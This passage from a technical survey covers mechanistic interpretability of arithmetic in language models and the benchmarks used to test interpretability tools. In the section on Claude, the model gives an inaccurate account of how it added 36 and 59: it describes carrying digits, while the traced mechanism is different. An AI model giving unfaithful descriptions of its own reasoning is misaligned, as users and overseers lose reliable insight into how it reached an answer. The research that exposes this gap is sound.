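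The two accounts overlap. The rule "the first number is even" is a wave of period 2, and a neuron that responds to a range of results could be a long wave cut off at a threshold. Researchers still disagree about whether the rules are a loose collection or parts of one procedure.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a case of the second kind. Layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B relies mostly on 28 neurons for addition. Removing them lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the answer's place on the circle for that period. Neurons that each look like a partial rule therefore carry out a calculation with waves together. Removing the two neurons of period 2 shifted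 probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as the table for 36 + 59 would suggest.

Other models may work differently. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites earlier work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single symbol.

### The method Claude used and the one it described

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then identified which features influenced the answer. They found two parallel paths. One combines "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other combines a last digit of 6 and a last digit of 9 into "the sum ends in 5", like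 an entry in a memorised addition table. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The trace for that conversation contained the same features as before and no such procedure. They explain that a model learns to add and to explain addition in separate ways, and that it learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data. The false description therefore doesn't require any intent to mislead, but asking a model how it calculates is a poor way to find out.

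The trace describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude, so the researchers tested parts of the trace by intervening on Claude itself. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the volume number was 36 and the journal's numbering counted from 1959, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

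Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trace can be incomplete, so failing to find a carrying step is weaker evidence than finding the two paths.

### Weekdays, months and hours

Calendar questions look like the most promising place to find modular addition in a language model. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that Mistral and Llama models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. It also gave an early reason for doubt, because GPT-2 has the circles too but fails at questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

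Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months using ordinary addition rather than addition modulo 12. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. They showed this by copying the relevant activations at layer 18 from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then tended to answer 14, and the copying never made a month more likely. Copying activations from 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer February.

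The best evidence comes from questions with the same answer but different sums. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, and rotation around a circle of twelve would make them identical, but the copied activations produced different numbers. On questions the model had failed, 63% of the copies still produced the correct sum, so many errors must arise when the model converts the sum to a month. A circle of months for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 has combined the two inputs.

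Copying the activations for 14 also raised the probability of 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for calendar questions. All the periods they found divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle, which explains why the two numbers are hard to tell apart.

The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. It doesn't explain how the model turns a sum of 14 into February. To steer the model towards a chosen sum with the waves alone, the researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, so other parts of the activations probably matter too.

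In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two weekdays on the circle represent anything in a model. They moved a weekday's activation steadily around the circle in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Moving the activation along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train, while moving it in a different direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. The circle therefore behaves like seven separate states, which fits the group C₇, whose irreps assign rotations only to its seven elements.

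### Why circles appear without being used

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle of months to the statistics of text, which would explain the circle even if the model doesn't calculate with it. How often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are. The table of these frequencies therefore commutes with shifts, so its eigenvectors are Fourier waves, by the argument Wang and colleagues used for the addition table. Karkada and colleagues prove that word embeddings learned from such statistics form circles, and their predictions match the geometry of representations in large language models.

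*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to every finite group. If a group's operations leave the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words unchanged, the learned embeddings consist of matrix entries of the group's irreps. For major and minor chords, the group is dihedral, and the embeddings form the circle of fifths. Irreps can therefore appear in a model even when its training task doesn't require multiplying group elements.

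Number frequencies can produce Fourier peaks even more simply. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The same peaks appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

They then trained models with 300 million parameters on altered text. In one version, they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often each number appeared overall. The peaks remained, but a linear probe could no longer read a number's last digit from its embedding. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 on the last digit and the LSTM scored about 0.

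Fu and colleagues prove that a peak in the spectrum is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work. When numbers are grouped by last digit, the peak shows that the ten groups have different average embeddings, but the numbers within each group may be so scattered that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues as examples of inferring modular structure from a spectrum. This criticism is a little unfair, because both teams also removed frequencies and measured how much performance fell. It applies fully to studies that show only a spectrum, though a probe also provides only correlational evidence.

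The periods depend on how people write numbers. Models trained to add in base 15 learned periods of 3, 5 and 15, while in base 16 the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies. The periods also depend on how a model splits up numbers. If it splits long numbers into blocks of three digits, each block of a sum is an addition modulo 1,000, apart from the carry. Models trained on such sums consistently learned periods of 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted into one block, the learned structure varied with the random seed and the training method.

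### What researchers lose outside small networks

In a group task, the multiplication table determines the group and so its possible irreps, but researchers studying a language model have to guess both. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, included the period of 100 partly because people count in tens. Llama-3.1-8B does not add months modulo 12, although that was the obvious guess.

Because its network is small, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* can also record the neurons' activations for every pair of operands in its artificial addition task. Keeping only the average and five Fourier components of these activations preserves the network's solution, and removing those five components makes the network fail.

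Researchers can also run a language model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but they can't list all the texts in which it adds. Lindsey and colleagues looked through examples of text that activated the 6 + 9 feature in Claude and found citations and astronomical tables among them. They still don't know how the model detects that such a passage calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

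## Known answers as tests of interpretability tools

Anthropic's researchers tested their trace of Claude's addition by intervening on the model, but they had no known correct answer to compare it with. Researchers do know how some small networks work, so they can run a general-purpose interpretability tool on one and check whether the tool finds the right parts. They get such networks by reverse engineering a network that has learned a known task, compiling a program directly into the weights, or training a network to follow a procedure they have chosen.

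### Tools tested on group networks

The known answer for a group network comes from research on trained networks, and it may not hold for every network. Wu and colleagues' account held for only 55 of their 100 S₅ networks, and Nguyen found the discrete-logarithm procedure with about 80% of the random seeds tried for multiplication modulo 113. Anyone who uses such a network to test an interpretability tool therefore has to check how that particular network works.

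*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses modular addition to test a method for splitting a layer's activations into features. The method starts with the standard approach, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. It then rotates these directions to align with those that most affect the next layer, and drops any that have no effect. In a network that adds modulo 113, a good feature should follow a single frequency and affect the output.

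The new method was better than PCA at leaving out irrelevant directions. In the middle layer, across five networks, it kept three irrelevant directions, compared with about 14 for PCA. But its features were not reliably purer. Among the 30 leading features of each network, the two methods found about the same number of single-frequency features in four networks. Only the fifth showed a large difference (13 against 5). On GPT-2-small, a language model, the new features were no easier to interpret than PCA's.

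One likely reason is that the method assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed meets this condition, because its five frequencies need only 10 of its 128 dimensions. Language models may well violate it, since many researchers think they store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called *superposition*.

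Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested a gradient-based tool that measures how much the outputs for each pair of inputs depend on the same weights. The strongest patterns in the resulting table (its leading eigenvectors) each assign a number to every input, so Lin could compare them with the waves that a network uses.

In a network of squaring neurons that adds modulo 29, the leading 56 patterns matched the waves in a and in b almost perfectly, and the next 56 matched the waves in a + b and a − b. The first match shows that the patterns depend on a alone or b alone, but not that the tool has found frequencies, because the network uses all 14 frequencies, and their sines and cosines can together build any function of a or b alone whose average is zero. The first 56 patterns also matched before training, which Lin traces to the one-hot inputs. The match with a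 + b is better evidence because it grew during training, and did so fastest around the time the network began to generalise.

A transformer trained on the same task gave a sharper test because it used only frequencies 1 and 12. The patterns scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of a possible 4 against waves of these two frequencies, while random directions scored at most 0.16. Lin then tried the tool on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. It beat PCA on 13 of the 14 grammatical categories tested, such as nouns and past-tense verbs. Lin acknowledges that all this evidence is correlational.

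### Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition

Few researchers, if any, have published comparable tests of sparse autoencoders or parameter decomposition on group networks. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into components that add up to the original network, seeking to minimize the number of components needed for any one input.

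Group networks would be an awkward test, because both tools look for parts that are rarely active. A modular-addition network uses all its key frequencies on every input, so neither tool gains much by separating them. A sparse autoencoder trained on the embeddings might instead learn one feature for each of the 113 numbers. It could then reconstruct each embedding from a single feature, the sparsest possible result, without revealing the circles. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) raises the related concern that circular and helical structures in language models may not fit the single directions that these tools look for.

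The known answers that researchers have used so far are simpler. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report that their method identifies known mechanisms in toy models better than its predecessor did. In an example from Goodfire, the company where they developed the method, a network represents five features in two dimensions. The method started with 20 components, kept one for each feature and shrank the other 15 almost to zero. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces a successor, which Goodfire has used on a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model for which there is no known answer to check the results against.

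*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features under superposition. The more a feature overlaps with others, the more the autoencoder shrinks it, and some features disappear.

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention and neuron layers can do. The compiler determines what each component does, so nobody has to reverse engineer the result. The paper compares ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without any familiar object to point it at.

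When a tool fails on a compiled network, the known answer is unlikely to be wrong, but a pass is less informative. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that no features are in superposition, so a tool tuned on them may not suit trained networks.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to turn compiled weights back into programs. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the originals. However, the model worked only with compiled weights, which have a much simpler form than those of trained networks.

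### Circuits planted by training

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known circuits and realistic weights. (A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that carries out a task.) Their collection, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which follow compiled programs. They trained each one as follows:

1. Assign each step of the program to a particular attention head or neuron layer.
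2. Run the program and the network on one input, but give one step the value it would have on a different input. Penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.
3. Swap the activations of a component that has no step assigned to it, and penalise any change in the output.

They added the third step to an existing method. Without it, parts of the network outside the intended circuit also affected the answer, even though the network passed every test of the intended components. With it, the main networks passed both kinds of test on all validation examples, and the distribution of their weights looked much more like that of an ordinary trained network.

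Gupta and colleagues then compared five tools for finding circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them and keeps those that matter, clearly beat a tool that learns which components to switch off. An earlier comparison had found the two about equally good, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand. The planted networks may have favored ACDC, because their gradients were unusually small, possibly as a result of how they were trained, and ACDC doesn't use gradients. Still, one gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

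### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared more tools, using both a planted circuit and ordinary language models. One task is to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They planted a circuit for this task in a small network, so they could directly check each tool's ranking of the connections. The score is the chance that a tool ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

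GPT-2-small has no planted circuit. There they kept only a tool's highest-ranked connections, fed the others activations from a contrasting sentence, and measured how far the model's preference between the two names departed from normal. They averaged this over circuits of many sizes, and 0 is the best score:

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2-small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
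| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Swap each connection's activation and measure the effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimate that effect from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Estimate it from gradients at several intermediate activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learn which connections to switch off | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Compare the vectors that components write and read | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The exact measurement did best on GPT-2-small but worse than guessing on the planted circuit, where approximations of it did well. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. This comparison includes only one planted network, so the ranking could change with another. Still, the disagreement is a reason for caution about the GPT-2 score, which measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's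 behaviour, not whether the model uses that circuit.

The benchmark's other half tests whether tools can find a particular variable inside a model. In the sum 17 + 25, for example, the ones digits produce a carry. If a tool has found the activations that store the carry, replacing them with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1-8B, a method trained to find the carry succeeded 65% of the time at its best layer. Selecting individual neurons gave 58%, selecting sparse-autoencoder features gave 55%, and swapping the whole activation gave 45%. In Gemma-2, all results were at chance.

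The tools may have failed because the models have no carry variable to find, a possibility that Mueller and colleagues accept. The correct sums are known, but it is only a guess that the models use a carry to compute them. Evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds using periodic functions makes the absence of a carry variable more plausible.

A better test uses the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The trained method found this variable with 91% success in Llama-3.1-8B and 93% in Gemma-2, so something in the models behaves like it. Neurons reached 73% and 84%, and sparse-autoencoder features reached 65% in both. Across the benchmark, the features were generally no better than neurons. The relevant neurons and features were selected in the same way, so the comparison is between the two dictionaries themselves.

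### Comparing two networks

Similarity measures, another kind of general-purpose tool, compare the internal features of two networks. Researchers often test them against behaviour. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses a benchmark called ReSi, which covers 14 architectures and seven datasets, with ten training runs each. In one of its tests, a measure scores well if the networks it rates as most alike also have the most similar accuracy or outputs. The known answer in this test is about how the networks behave, not which algorithms they use.

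Scores on group networks are hard to find, but we can calculate them for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that Schlesinger and colleagues used for equivariance. CKA compares two tables of similarities between inputs. Suppose two networks add modulo 113 by rotation, each embeds the numbers on five circles of equal size, and they share one of their five frequencies. Tables from different frequencies are orthogonal, so the CKA of the embeddings is 1/5. If the networks share no frequency, it is 0, the lowest possible score, even though both follow the same procedure. Chughtai and colleagues' four transformers were close to this case, with almost no frequencies in common.

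Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that two-layer linear networks can be similar in function or in internal features without being similar in both. A network must adopt task-specific features to be robust to noise in its weights, but not to generalise well. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) concludes from experiments on models and brains that no single measure fully captures representational correspondence.

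### Many explanations for one small network

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour and passes every intervention may still not be the right one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a network small enough to search completely. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

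Eighty-five circuits in the network still compute XOR perfectly after everything else is deleted. Each circuit can be interpreted by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matches the neuron's activation. The circuits have an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. XOR can be computed, for instance, as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". They tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activations between inputs, much as in InterpBench, and found 159 assignments of steps to neurons that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

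Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of successful assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone, and each also worked when attached to the complete earlier layers.

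How much this matters depends on how many of the explanations really conflict. Two sets of neurons can each be sufficient to compute XOR if the network has redundant neurons. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as a conflict, so their totals include such cases. Different descriptions can also both be true, as Wu and colleagues showed for irreps and cosets on S₅. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a definition of when two interpretations are equivalent and relates equivalence to how similar the circuits' internal features are.

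Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations can coexist when they serve different purposes or describe different levels of detail, and that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But two different algorithms still passed every swap when they held the purpose and the level of detail fixed, and redundant components in the network don't explain that result.

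XOR offers few chances to catch a false explanation because, apart from noise, it has only four inputs, compared with 14,400 for S₅. But more inputs help only if the interventions distinguish between the rival explanations, and the sign reversals on S₅ did not.

The result also raises a question about InterpBench, because its answer key depends on swapping activations too. Penalising components outside the planted circuits rules out some alternatives, and Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend that an explanation justify whatever it leaves out. But when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, those outside components did affect the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

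More flexible tools may make the ambiguity worse. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, in which nonlinear methods were substantially better at locating variables. But these methods also have more ways to fit a variable that the model doesn't use. A useful test would be to run them on planted networks that lack the variable and count how often they wrongly detect it.

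### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool that can't find the right circuit in their networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models either. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues write that if ambiguity disappears in large models, somebody has to demonstrate why.

A tool's failure on a network with a known algorithm should lower our trust in the tool, but we need to find the cause to know by how much. The failure matters more if its cause also exists in large models, and sometimes it doesn't. Tools that rely on gradients may have struggled on InterpBench because the gradients in its models are unusually small, and a sparse autoencoder might miss the frequencies in a group network because every input uses all of them.

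Theory could help by predicting which features a tool ought to find. Wang and colleagues point out that training need not discover Fourier features just because they can carry out modular addition. Their derivation starts from the statistics of the data, and Karkada and colleagues did something similar for the circle of months in language models. Such predictions would let researchers check a tool's results without first reverse engineering the network.

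In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect that a general theory of training will support interpretability, much as physics supports biology. They also expect that a theory that works for realistic networks will fail in many small or handcrafted cases. If they are right, networks trained on group tasks may be a poor place to test a theory meant for frontier models.

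A tool's success on these networks is harder to draw conclusions from than its failure. Gupta and colleagues warn that each of their networks has only one algorithmic circuit, while a language model handles many subtasks at once. They left out sparse autoencoders because their networks have too few features to show superposition. Tests on small, clean networks may therefore favour tools that break down when features overlap. The method by Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues may be an example, since it had some success on modular addition but little on GPT-2-small.

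People who analyse group networks also start with an advantage, because they can work out the right basis from the group. Nguyen concludes from modular multiplication that the basis has to match the algebra of the task, and nobody knows in advance which basis is right for a frontier model.

Lin's tool avoids part of this problem because it found patterns with frequencies 1 and 12 without any information about the group. But Lin had to know the waves already to recognise them, and the scoring on Gemma relied on grammatical labels. Tests like these can't show whether a tool would reveal a concept that nobody has thought to label.
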